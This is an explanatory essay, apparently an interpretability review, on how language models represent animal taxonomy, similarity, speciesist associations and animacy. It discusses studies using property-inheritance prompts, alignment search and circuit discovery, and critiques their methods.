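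### Whales, bats and fish

The same geometry also appears outside living things. Nava and Wyart found it under "cognition", and Park and colleagues found it for solids and fluids and for scientists and contestants. None of these categories is based on common ancestry. The geometry reflects "is a" hierarchies in language, and the one for animals is particularly tidy.

WordNet is not a biological taxonomy either, since its compilers recorded how English words relate. The groups it places under "animal" include "chordate", "invertebrate" and "aquatic vertebrate". Even some familiar categories don't match evolutionary descent. A lungfish shares a more recent ancestor with a cow than with a trout, so no branch of the evolutionary tree contains all the fish and nothing else. A crocodile is more closely related to a sparrow than to a lizard. When Park and colleagues plot "mammal", "bird", "fish"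 and "reptile" as four corners of a solid, they are using everyday English categories, and a good fit doesn't show whether the model also represents the biological ones. Testing that would require checking whether "crocodile" lies nearer to the birds than "lizard" does.

Whales are a clearer test of whether the arrangement follows biological classification or the way people write about animals. Textbooks classify them as mammals, but most sentences about them mention the sea, as do most sentences about tuna. Sakata and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.1 8B in which the maps correctly placed "dolphin" in Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but at the next step up chose "fish" instead of "mammal". The model could presumably have picked "mammal" if asked, because the researchers had kept only relations that it got right in a multiple-choice quiz. We would expect this error if the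 arrangement depended on which words appear together, but it is a single example that the researchers chose as an illustration. It could also reflect habitat, which, like biological class, makes animals seem alike to people.

Bats are mammals that people often write about as flying animals, but their position is hard to interpret because "bat" has only one unembedding vector for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. The word lists of Park and colleagues also include each word under every sense that WordNet gives it. If "bat" is far from the other mammals, the reason might be its association with birds or with baseball.

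The theory of Nava and Wyart suggests a better test. It assumes that how often two words co-occur depends on their distance in the tree plus a fluctuation specific to that pair, but its derivation ignores the fluctuations. The fluctuation is presumably large for "whale" and "fish", which appear together in text far more often than their places in the tree would imply. If a model's vectors follow the text, "whale" should be closer to "fish" than the tree predicts, by an amount that grows with the fluctuation. If the model has learned the classification itself, this extra closeness should be smaller or absent. A few hundred pairs like this, with ambiguous names removed, would be better evidence of whether models learn biological classification than another thousand pairs on which the tree and the text agree.

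## What besides classification makes two animals alike to a model?

Suppose a prompt states that all birds have some invented property. A model that relies only on classification should extend the property equally to robins and penguins, because both are birds, but not to bats. A model that relies on resemblance should extend it more readily to robins than to penguins, and might well extend it to bats. Psychologists call this kind of inference *property inheritance*.

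People don't follow classification strictly. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) describes a 1998 study by the psychologist Steven Sloman. People in the study extended new properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. Sloman concluded that people might be judging similarity rather than consulting a stored tree of categories. But he didn't test pairs such as birds and bats, so his results don't show whether people also extend properties to similar animals outside the category.

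### Extending an invented property

Rodriguez and colleagues ran a version of this test on four instruction-tuned models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters: two sizes of Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A typical prompt asked, "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" is a made-up word, the models could not have learned which animals are daxable. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No":

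$$P_{\text{rel}}(\text{Yes})=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

The names came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday things. The database gave 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members. For each category, the researchers added an equal number of non-members. Half were the non-members most similar to the category, and half were the least similar.

Researchers measured similarity in two ways. The first used text-based vectors for word senses, which separate the animal "bat" from the sports equipment. The second used vectors fitted to people's choices when they looked at three things and picked the odd one out. On the second measure, eagles have a similarity of 0.95 to birds in general, and penguins 0.82. Some non-birds score higher than penguins, including bees at 0.92 and gazelles at 0.87, while a cabinet scores 0.08. Penguins and bees are therefore useful test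 cases, because bees score as more similar to birds even though only penguins are birds.

The models' answers agreed with category membership for 79% to 90% of pairs. They also depended on whether the question asked about the same property as the prompt's statement. When the prompt stated that birds are daxable but asked whether robins "have feps", the models preferred "No" in 83% to 98% of cases.

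The models' scores also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 for the measure from people and 0.26 to 0.42 for the measure from text. Some of the higher correlation with the human measure is probably due to classification. On that measure, a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, so members tend to be close to it. In the held-out data, "more similar than the median" and "member of the category" agreed for 66% of pairs on the human measure and 53% on the text measure. A model that used only membership would therefore correlate better with the human measure than with the text measure.

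Comparing pairs with the same membership avoids this problem. On average, all four models were more likely to extend a property to similar members than to dissimilar ones, and the same was true for non-members. For example, given the premise that sea animals are daxable, Gemma 2 9B gave "Yes" a relative probability of 0.99 for whales and 0.74 for coral, which are both members. For non-members, it gave 0.42 for aquariums and 0.05 for racks.

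Membership usually determined which answer was more probable, and similarity changed the margin. Among similar non-members, the average rose above 0.5 only for Llama 3 8B on the human measure. Some individual pairs also exceeded 0.5, such as the inference from garden tools to spears, a false positive to which Gemma 2 9B gave 0.55. Rodriguez and colleagues report that similarity explains many of the models' false positives and false negatives, but they do not say what share.

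A strict hierarchy also has a direction, since what is true of birds in general should be true of robins, but a property of robins need not belong to all birds. The models were not very sensitive to this direction. Reversing pairs of a category and its member changed the preference from "Yes" to "No" in 24% of cases for Gemma 2 2B and 49% for Gemma 2 9B. We would expect this if the models relied heavily on similarity, which is the same in both directions. But it can be reasonable to guess that birds share a property of robins, and people do this too. The figure for Gemma 2 2B also rose to 55% with a different prompt format, so it is weak evidence about how the model represents categories.

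### Searching for membership inside the model

A model could represent category membership and resemblance separately and combine them only when it produces an answer. To test this, Rodriguez and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, a method for finding the part of an activation that plays a particular role in a computation.

The search starts from the hypothesis that the model combines two facts, "birds are daxable" and "a robin is a kind of bird", to conclude that robins are daxable. The researchers wanted to find where the model stores the second fact, which is either true or false for each pair of names.

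They then took two prompts that differed only in this fact. The *base* prompt asked whether orchids share a property of birds, and the correct answer was "No". The *source* prompt asked the same about robins, and the correct answer was "Yes". As in activation patching, they copied part of the source's activation into the base run at the same layer and position. If the copied part carries category membership, the answer about orchids should change to "Yes".

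The difficulty is choosing which part to copy. Membership may be spread over thousands of entries, with no single entry that represents it. The search therefore learns a rotation, which describes the same activation using a new set of axes, and copies only some of the new coordinates:

$$b'=R^{\top}\big(m\odot Rs+(1-m)\odot Rb\big)$$

Here *s* and *b* are the source and base activations, and R is the rotation. The list *m* has a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each one to leave unchanged. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and Rᵀ rotates the result back.

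Suppose the base activation is (3, 1) and the source activation is (5, 7). Apart from a constant factor, one rotation replaces the two entries with their sum and their difference. The base then has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and the source has a sum of 12 and a difference of −2. Copying only the difference from the source to the base gives a sum of 4 and a difference of −2, which corresponds to the activation (1, 3). Copying individual entries from the source could not have produced this result.

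Training adjusts the rotation and the number of copied coordinates until the answers match the hypothesis as often as possible. The researchers then apply the rotation to new prompts and measure the share of answers that match the hypothesis, which is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Because this kind of search can find effects even in untrained models, Rodriguez and colleagues ran a control. They replaced "Yes" and "No" with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" and trained the rotation again. The control always scored lower, but sometimes only slightly. For pairs chosen with the human similarity measure, the best score in Gemma 2 9B was 0.85 with the real answers and 0.79 with the control. The difference of 0.06 is a better guide to what the search found than the 0.85 score.

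The location of the effect is more reassuring. Copying worked poorly at the first name in the prompt and much better at the last token of the second name, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. That token is the earliest position at which the model could compare both names.

### Does the same subspace carry resemblance?

The next experiment trained the search only on easy pairs, which were similar members and dissimilar non-members. For birds, these would be pairs like eagles and cabinets. Membership and resemblance both give the right answer for these pairs, so the search could have found either one. Scores fell in every model when the test used hard pairs, which were dissimilar members and similar non-members. On the human similarity measure, the best score fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in Mistral 7B and from 0.95 to 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B. This means at least some of what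 the search had found was resemblance.

This might only mean that the search had no reason to prefer membership. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore trained it on all kinds of pairs together, so that only membership fitted the data, and tested it again on the hard ones:

| Model | Text similarity, all pairs | Text similarity, hard pairs | Human similarity, all pairs | Human similarity, hard pairs |
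|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The scores still fell, by 0.03 to 0.05 on the text measure and by 0.17 to 0.18 on the human measure. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models' representations.

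That may be too strong. The hard pairs are also the ones on which resemblance pulls the models' ordinary answers away from membership. The intervention replaces only part of the activation, so the rest of the base run still contains information about the original names. If resemblance affected the answer through that information, the scores would fall even if the copied part carried only membership. The results for Gemma 2 9B are also puzzling. On the human measure, the rotation trained only on easy pairs scored 0.86 on the hard ones, while the rotation trained on all kinds of pairs scored 0.67. If the second rotation isolated membership better, it should have scored higher. This search failed to separate membership from resemblance, but a different search might succeed.

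The mixture could also depend on the property. "Daxable" could describe anatomy or behaviour, and the prompt doesn't specify which. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that people would expect bears and whales to share a detail of their arteries, because both are mammals, but might expect tigers and eagles to study their food in the same way before attacking. If models make the same distinction, the similarity between a tiger and an eagle would depend on which property the prompt is about.

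### Do models and people agree on what is similar?

Early comparisons between models and people suggested that models have no stable similarities. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues measured the similarities among 30 things, 15 of them reptiles and amphibians and 15 of them tools. They used three tasks: listing features, choosing which of two things is more like a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. They built a map of the 30 things from each task, rotated and scaled the maps to fit each other as closely as possible, and calculated how much of the variation in one map's distances the other accounted for.

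The human maps shared 96%, 84% and 72% of their variation, although the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other data from Americans about two decades later. GPT-3, the study's main model, was less consistent. Its map from pairwise ratings accounted for less than half the variation in its maps from the other two tasks. Suresh and colleagues suggested that a language model may have no stable core of concepts, because it computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text.

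Most of this inconsistency came from the rating task. GPT-3's maps from features and from three-way choices shared 72% of their variation, as much as the least similar pair of human maps. The model may have been bad at using a numerical scale. The choice of items, reptiles and tools, also made it easier for people's maps to agree. Those maps clearly separated the two groups but showed little structure within each, so a high score mostly reflects agreement that reptiles differ from tools.

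In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used activations and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They prompted LLaMA3-70B, a base model, with a few example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word. For each item in THINGS, the prompt then ended with the item's description and an arrow, and the model had to supply the word. They took the activation at this last arrow in the second-to-last layer. The item's name had not yet appeared, so ambiguous names such as "bat" and names that split into several tokens could not distort the measurement.

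The arrangement of the activations became more stable as the researchers added examples. They used representational similarity analysis to compare each arrangement with the one the model formed after 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. The model's similarities also matched human ratings better than those from FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. On a standard set of 999 word pairs, the correlation with human ratings was 0.78 for the model and 0.46 for FastText.

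The match was weaker on the odd-one-out choices. The model's similarities predicted 52.4% of individual human choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText. Random guessing among three things would get a third right, and because people disagree with one another, the highest achievable score is about 67.7%. The model's score was therefore a little over halfway between chance and that maximum. It did worst when people chose by colour or texture, which they could see in the pictures but the model could only infer from text.

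Xu and colleagues also tested whether the activations arrange animals by features such as size. They subtracted the activation for an ant from the one for a whale to get a direction for size, then compared the animals' positions along it with human ratings. They repeated this for other features and other kinds of things, and the median correlation across all 52 combinations was 0.82. Two animals can therefore be close together on size, speed or danger but belong to different branches of the tree. However, the prompts asked the model to rate the feature being tested, so these arrangements may be less pronounced when a prompt merely mentions an animal.

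The two studies tested different kinds of stability, which may help explain why they seem to contradict each other. Suresh and colleagues changed the task and compared the answers, while Xu and colleagues kept the task, changed the examples, and compared activations. An arrangement could be stable across every set of examples in one task and still change with the task. Xu and colleagues also note that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text. The later study used a much stronger model and about 60 times as many things, so the method can't be the only reason the results differ. Recording one recent model's activations during all three of the 2023 tasks would help explain the difference.

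Using definitions as prompts also poses a problem, because a definition normally includes the category of the thing it defines. If the definition of a robin begins "a small songbird", the prompt already contains part of the classification. Activations at the arrow may then look more orderly than activations at the word "robin" in a sentence about a garden.

### Pets, livestock and game

People also group animals by how they use them. The 44 categories in the property-inheritance study included "livestock" and "seafood" alongside "mammal", "bird" and "insect". The study's taxonomy therefore includes some social categories.

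Older work found traces of these categories in word vectors. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, 2022) analysed vectors derived from billions of words of English conversation, film, books and internet text. Words for concern and value were closer to words for humans than to words for many other animals, and the vectors also showed a bias in favour of companion animals. According to Faunalytics' *The Language Of Speciesism*, the study distinguished companion animals, appealing wild animals such as dolphins, unappealing ones such as snakes, and animals that people eat. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) similarly compared farmed and non-farmed animals in two other sets of word vectors. Word vectors summarise which words people use together, so any model trained on similar text could have learned these patterns.

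In one experiment in *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), four language models were asked to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, they approved or raised no objection 59.4% of the time on average. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused or objected 95% of the time. Euphemisms appeared in 53.8% of the continuations about farmed animals and 22.2% of those about the other animals. Justifications of violence appeared in 19.4% and 0.6%, respectively.

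The models treated animals differently depending on whether people in Western countries usually eat them. Biological classification does not explain this pattern. Pigs and dogs are both mammals, but the models treated pigs like chickens. Cows are more closely related to dolphins than to pigs, but the models treated cows like pigs. Whether an animal is a pet does not explain the pattern either, because the models grouped dolphins with dogs. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception, since it objected to 71.1% of the prompts about farmed animals, so the pattern also depends on how developers have trained a model to respond.

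A second experiment used 1,003 first-person statements about using animals, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, 17 models labelled 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. The first figure is hard to interpret because every statement was meant to be speciesist, so a model that always gave that label would have scored 100%. The differences between uses are more informative. The models labelled 49% of the statements about fur as morally wrong, compared with 38% for hunting, 30% for leather and 28% for meat.

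The models' judgments also varied by species. They condemned 69% of the statements about rabbits and 27% of those about sheep. Both are plant-eating mammals that people raise for meat, but rabbits are also common pets, which could explain some of the gap. The statements may also have described different uses of the two animals. Separating these explanations would require comparing statements that differ only in the animal's name.

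Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models questionnaires that psychologists had used with people. On a 1-to-7 scale of agreement with speciesist attitudes, the models averaged between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans averaged about 3.6. But when the models had to choose between two sinking boats, they nearly always saved one human rather than several dogs or pigs, even 100 of them. They showed this preference more strongly than adults or children did.

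The models were more even-handed when the prompt stated how mentally capable each individual was. When asked whether to give a life-saving medicine to a human or an equally capable chimpanzee, all seven were indifferent, whereas people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven favoured it. The researchers suggest that models may weigh mental capacity rather than species, but call this tentative because the prompts drew attention to capacity. They also assume that the questionnaires were in the models' training data.

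All of this evidence comes from models' answers, not their activations. A model might refuse to continue a phrase about eating a dog because its activations group dogs with cats and apart from pigs. It might also refuse because its training discouraged responses to such phrases, even if the three animals were equally far apart in its activations. Some researchers have begun to look inside models. *Speciesism in the Assistant Axis*, a 2026 conference poster by Gupta and Brazilek, concerns probing post-trained models for "compassion vectors".

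A probe for social categories would need animals whose use doesn't follow their biological class. For example, people farm pigs and chickens but keep dogs and parrots as pets, though pigs and dogs are mammals and chickens and parrots are birds. If a probe learned to separate farmed mammals from pet mammals and then also separated chickens from parrots, biological class couldn't explain the result. Resemblance could still explain it, because farmed animals may look alike in ways that pets don't. The property-inheritance results make this a serious concern, because even a search that only had to learn category membership did worse when members looked unusual. Researchers would therefore have to match the animals for resemblance too, perhaps using the odd-one-out judgments, before concluding that a model represents livestock as a separate group.

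## How does a model tell living things from objects?

Linguists use the term *animacy* for the distinction between living things, such as pigs, and objects, such as tables. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) defines an animate thing as one that is alive and sentient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) also counts anything that can act on purpose. The two definitions agree on pigs and tables but differ on banks, which aren't alive but do act on purpose, at least in the way people write about them.

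Some languages mark animacy in their grammar. Russian has different forms for animate and inanimate direct objects, and Georgian verbs agree in number with animate subjects but stay singular with inanimate ones. English has almost no such marking. It shows animacy mainly through the words that appear with a noun, since only animate things normally walk or think, and through mild preferences such as "John's book" over "the book of John". A model trained only on English text has to learn the distinction from these indirect cues.

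One clue is whether a noun tends to name the doer of an action or the thing acted upon. *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures* (Gregorio, Gay and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label nouns in 11 languages as human, otherwise animate, or inanimate. In every language, human nouns appeared as the doer more often than chance would predict, and as the thing acted upon less often. Readers can use this regularity too. In *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022), speakers of English and Russian found it easiest to tell subject from object when the subject was animate and the object wasn't, and they often guessed wrong when the reverse was true.

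### Are people more animate than animals?

Linguists usually treat animacy as a scale. In the version based on grammar, the speaker ("I") comes first, followed by the person addressed, other people, animals and objects. One dialect of Wambaya, an Australian language, has different plural endings for humans and animals.

People's ratings give a different order. *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy* (Li, 2025) describes a study in which 126 students rated how animate 72 nouns were, on a scale up to 100. Dogs, giraffes, cows, squirrels, babies and mothers all averaged above 95. Teachers, princes and queens averaged around 90, about the same as worms and flies. In a larger survey, 1,500 people rated animals, especially mammals and birds, above humans on being alive, reproducing and being likely to move.

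Li tested whether two older models, BERT and GPT-2, rank humans, animals and objects by animacy as people's ratings do or as grammar does. For up to 50 common nouns in each category, Li averaged each noun's activations over up to 30 sentences. Li then subtracted the average for objects from the average for animals to get a direction for animacy, and scored each word by its position along it. Animals scored above humans, and humans above objects, in every layer of BERT. GPT-2 had the same order in all but its last layer, though the gap between animals and humans was statistically significant in only four of the twelve layers. Li concludes that the models follow people's ratings rather than grammar.

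However, the direction is biased towards animals because it is computed from the same animal words that it then scores. Suppose activations had two entries, one for animacy and one for everything else that is typical of animal words, such as fur and farms, with objects at (0, 0), animals at (1, 1) and people at (1.5, 0). The direction from objects to animals is diagonal, so animals score 1.41 along it and people score 1.06, even though people are more animate in this example. A direction built from people and objects would have the opposite bias. The experiment is good evidence that both models separate people and animals from objects, but it can't show whether they represent people or animals as more animate.

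Usage doesn't settle how to classify animals either. Gregorio and colleagues found that nouns for animals are used less consistently than nouns for humans or objects. In word order, for example, they could not distinguish animals from humans. This may be partly because their animal category also included plants, microbes and imaginary beings, and because it was small, with 849 nouns in their English data compared with 3,085 for humans and 22,375 for inanimate things.

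### A peanut in love

A model could pass a simple test of animacy by learning which words occur together. Hanna and colleagues first gave ten models, from GPT-2 to the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, pairs of sentences such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses". The models gave the sensible sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs, and people preferred it in 86%. But "blouses" rarely follows "kissed by" in text, so a model could favor the sensible sentence without representing blouses as lifeless.

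Stories in which an object comes to life are a better test, because the word's usual associations give the wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues borrowed their stories from two studies of human listeners and readers. In one story, a nurse comforts an oar that has been in a boating accident, and in the control version she comforts a sailor. The original researchers had recorded the *N400*, an electrical brain response that is stronger when a word doesn't fit its context. The N400 was high when the oar first appeared, but by the third sentence it was no higher for the oar than for the sailor.

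The counterpart in a model is *surprisal*, which is high when the model gave a word a low probability:

$$\text{surprisal}(w)=-\log_2 p(w\mid\text{context})$$

A word with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In all the models, surprisal was much higher for "oar" than for "sailor" at first mention, and it fell steeply for both by the third sentence. The difference was still statistically significant at that point in all but the largest models. Brain recordings are noisy and surprisal isn't, so a small difference is easier to detect in a model. That may be part of why the models look slower to adapt than people.

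A transformer can also lower its surprisal just by copying an earlier word. A second set of stories rules this out by ending on a new word. After several sentences about a diamond that talks and likes to sing, the story ends by describing it as either "foolish" or "valuable". Without the story, every model gave "valuable" a higher probability than "foolish" as a description of a diamond. With the story, "foolish" became more likely, in over 90% of stories for the large models. People's brain responses followed the same pattern.

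The third set measured adaptation using verbs and adjectives that don't repeat. In one example, a peanut wins the jackpot, has a big smile on its face and is then "amazed" at its luck. The models' surprisal was only slightly lower at the second of these words than at the first, while people's N400 dropped sharply. The gap between the peanut and an ordinary "fellow" was smaller in larger models but remained significant in all of them. The largest model tested is small by 2026 standards, so the gap may have closed in newer models.

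A model could produce all of these results without representing the peanut as alive. By the end of a story about smiling and winning money, "elated" is a likely word whoever the story is about. Hanna and colleagues point to a simple model by other researchers that reproduces the effect without using any information about the object.

They therefore reduced the context to a single verb. Each of 10,000 prompts gave an object one thing that only animate beings do, as in "The chair spoke and began to". They compared the model's probabilities for the next word with its probabilities after "The woman began to" (or another human noun) and after "The chair began to". The measure was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ:

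$$D_{KL}(A\,\|\,O)=\sum_w A(w)\log_2\frac{A(w)}{O(w)}$$

Here A is the set of probabilities after the human noun, and O is the set after the talking object. Suppose there were only two possible words, "laugh" and "ring", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a person and the reverse for a telephone. The divergence is 2.54. If one verb changed the telephone's probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would fall to 0.53.

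The extra verb brought every model's predictions closer to those for a person. In the OPT models, and slightly in LLaMA, the predictions ended up closer to those for a person than to those for an ordinary object. Verbs for mental acts had a stronger effect than verbs for physical ones. The effect also varied widely between prompts. One model's most likely next word was "angry" after "The cart noticed and was very", but "ring" after "The telephone sighed and began to". People's earlier animacy ratings for the nouns explained none of this variation.

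### Looking for the circuit

These experiments cover only what models predict. Punzo and colleagues searched for the components responsible, in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Their test sentences come in pairs that differ in one verb:

- "The victim was examined by the"
- "The victim was blinded by the"

The first sentence should continue with a person, and the second with something like a flash or an explosion. GPT 5.4 proposed nouns such as "victims", "bridges" and "files", with matching verbs, which gave 20,000 pairs. Another model then removed implausible sentences. The researchers kept the 9,532 pairs in which none of the four tokenizers splits the noun or the verb.

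No single next word is correct, so they compared two lists of about 450 nouns each (slightly fewer in some models). A model's *logit* for a word is its raw score before the scores become probabilities. For a sentence *x*, the measure is the average logit of the animate words A minus that of the inanimate words I:

$$m(x)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\text{logit}(a\mid x)-\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\text{logit}(i\mid x)$$

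A model succeeds on a pair if *m* is positive after "examined" and negative after "blinded". The four models succeeded on 45% to 50% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing both signs at random. The test is strict. If *m* falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the verb has had the right effect, but the pair still counts as a failure because the model leans towards persons after both verbs.

The search for a circuit used only pairs on which the model had succeeded. It treats the model as a network in which each attention head and each feed-forward block is a node, with an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. Qwen 3 4B has roughly 690,000 such edges, too many to patch one by one. The researchers instead estimated each edge's importance with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients:

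$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_{x_v}L\Big(z'_u+\tfrac{k}{n}(z_u-z'_u)\Big)$$

The first factor is the difference between component *u*'s output in the "blinded" run (z′) and in the "examined" run (z). The second is how strongly the result, L = −*m*, responds to a small change in the input of component *v*. Averaging over *n* points between the two runs prevents an important edge from scoring zero just because the response is flat at one point.

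They then copied the highest-scoring edges from the "examined" run into the "blinded" run, adding more until the copied edges restored at least 85% of the difference. This share is the circuit's *faithfulness*:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{blinded}}}{m_{\text{examined}}-m_{\text{blinded}}}$$

For example, if *m* is 2 after "examined" and −1 after "blinded", and the copied edges raise the second value to 1.55, faithfulness is 2.55/3, or 0.85.

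Qwen reached 85% with 1.74% of its edges. The other models needed between 7% and 13%, a larger share than researchers have found for tasks such as comparing numbers or naming a country's capital. Although Qwen's circuit is a smaller share of its model, it has more edges (12,017) than Gemma's (4,992) or GPT-2's (1,342).

The circuits passed several checks. Random sets of edges of the same size restored almost nothing, and searches on three different samples of sentences found largely the same edges. Disabling the top 20 edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.06 in every model, while disabling the most damaging other set of 20 left it at 0.58 or more. A new search that excluded the original circuit found no substitute.

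### What the circuit does with a verb

Feed-forward blocks matter far more in these circuits than attention heads, and the first layer's block ranks at or near the top in all four models. It has little direct effect on the final scores, but later blocks use its output to shift the prediction towards persons or causes. The attention heads attend to much the same positions after "examined" as after "blinded", so they seem to move information about the verb without selecting it. The path is clearest in Llama, where an early head moves information from the verb to "by" and a later one moves it from "by" to "the".

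The high importance of the edge from the input to the first block is unsurprising. The two sentences differ only in the verb, and disabling an edge here means replacing its value with the one from the other sentence. Disabling the edge where the verb enters the network is therefore close to replacing "examined" with "blinded". This would hurt performance on any task that depends on the verb, whether or not the task involved animacy.

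Punzo and colleagues also plotted the verbs' lists of numbers at the network's input, before the first layer, and the verbs that call for a person were already clearly separate from those that call for a cause. Word co-occurrence could easily produce this separation, as it can produce much of the tree of animal names, because different words follow "examined by" and "blinded by" in ordinary text.

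The circuit uses a verb to predict what sort of noun will follow. The experiment never gives it a noun such as "dog" to classify, so it doesn't test whether a model uses the same components to represent a dog as a living thing.

### Changing the sentences and the answers

A general mechanism for animacy should also work on other sentences. Punzo and colleagues tried their circuits on passive sentences from BLiMP, a standard set of grammar tests, with beginnings such as "Amanda was respected by some". They also replaced the two noun lists with a list of people's names and a list of names of places, products, works and organisations. The table gives the share of correct answers for the full model and then for the circuit alone.

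| Model | New sentences | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.85 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.92 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.89 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.17 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.84 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.79 | 0.94 / 0.52 |

(The full models score 1.00 in the middle column because the researchers kept only pairs that they got right.)

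The circuits mostly still work after one change, except Qwen's on the new sentences, but fail when both changes are made. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for animacy-sensitive completion but not *the* circuit for animacy. A new search using the names found circuits that shared many edges with the originals. In Llama, 1,272 of the new circuit's 1,358 edges were also in the original.

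The last column may exaggerate the failure. Every BLiMP sentence calls for a person, so a circuit that always preferred persons would score 1 and one that never did would score 0. GPT-2's circuit fell from 0.95 to 0.05 when the answers changed, but a circuit that had only lost the information should score nearer 0.5. The drop looks more like a constant preference for one list over the other, which could come from the names themselves. Sentences that call for a cause would show whether the circuit still responds to the verb.

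Uneven transfer also occurs outside animacy. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) examined two grammatical phenomena and found a localised mechanism shared across constructions for only one of them. Models also differ in how animacy influences their choice between active and passive, and some diverge from people, as Li, Cong and Francis (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Animacy*.

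### Persons and causes

Punzo and colleagues' circuit separates agents who act on purpose from inanimate causes. They wanted to study that contrast, so their animate word list contains only persons, such as "officer", "farmer" and "detective". Their inanimate list contains events, phenomena, states, artefacts, substances and natural objects. Neither list includes a living thing that isn't a person, such as "dog" or "oak", so it is unknown whether the circuit separates living things from lifeless ones.

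Animals would be a useful test because the model could group them with either people or inanimate things. After "The shepherd was bitten by the", the next word is probably an animal, which is alive and acts with some purpose, though perhaps not in the way a detective does when examining a victim. If the verbs that favour "detective" also favour "dog", the circuit might respond to life or sentience. If "dog" behaves more like "storm", the circuit responds to deliberate human action.

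Other studies leave the same gap. Hanna and colleagues also compared humans with objects because they expected a strong contrast to be easier to measure, and *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024) did so for the same reason. But Vihman and Nelson note in *Effects of Animacy in Grammar and Cognition* (2019) that grammar across languages requires finer distinctions than animate versus inanimate.

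### Robots, software and committees

Committees, companies and courts are missing for a different reason. Punzo and colleagues left out of both lists every word that can mean a group. Gregorio and colleagues also excluded such nouns, because "state", "team" and "traffic" differ too much in animacy to form one class. These exclusions make the data cleaner, but they remove the nouns that are grammatically most like words for people without naming living things. English uses the same verbs for these groups as for people, as when committees reject proposals and courts overturn verdicts.

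The test with names does include organisations, as inanimate answers. An accounting firm's name would be a good way to continue "The file was audited by", but the measure counts it against the model. Some of the lower scores for names could therefore come from models treating firms as agents, which is normal in English.

Machines and tools count as inanimate because they are artefacts, but this classification fits poorly with verbs that describe what machines do. When the researchers asked GPT 5.4 for verbs that imply a physical force, the researchers' examples included "deleted" and "erased", although people and programs both delete files. One of the weakest contrasts they report is between "The program was reviewed by the" and "The program was encrypted by the", where *m* differs by at most 0.1 in any model. It differs by more than 3 between "planted" and "choked" when the sentence is about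 a tree. Encryption is a deliberate act that people do with software, so the models may not be wrong to treat "reviewed" and "encrypted" alike. However, this is one hand-picked example, and the measure averages over hundreds of nouns, few of which suit either sentence.

The talking telephone and the noticing cart are the closest we have to evidence about machines. They show how much one verb can change a model's prediction, but not how a model treats a machine doing its ordinary job, such as a robot welding a car door, which nobody has to imagine has come to life.

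The existing circuits could be used to answer some of this without a new search. One would copy the same edges from the "examined" run into the "blinded" run and also record the logits for lists of animals, machines and groups. If the logits for "committee" and "detective" rose but the logit for "dog" did not, the circuit would be tracking who can act on purpose, and being alive would matter little. The verbs would have to be chosen carefully, because a committee can examine a victim but can't kiss one. Vihman et al. (2018), in *Animacy Distinctions Arise from Iterated Learning*, tie animacy to agency and intention but argue that its role in grammar goes beyond who does what in a sentence. Animacy may also depend on how much of a mind people attribute to a thing, and a test that allows only two answers can't measure differences of degree.

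## How are institutions and software systems grouped?

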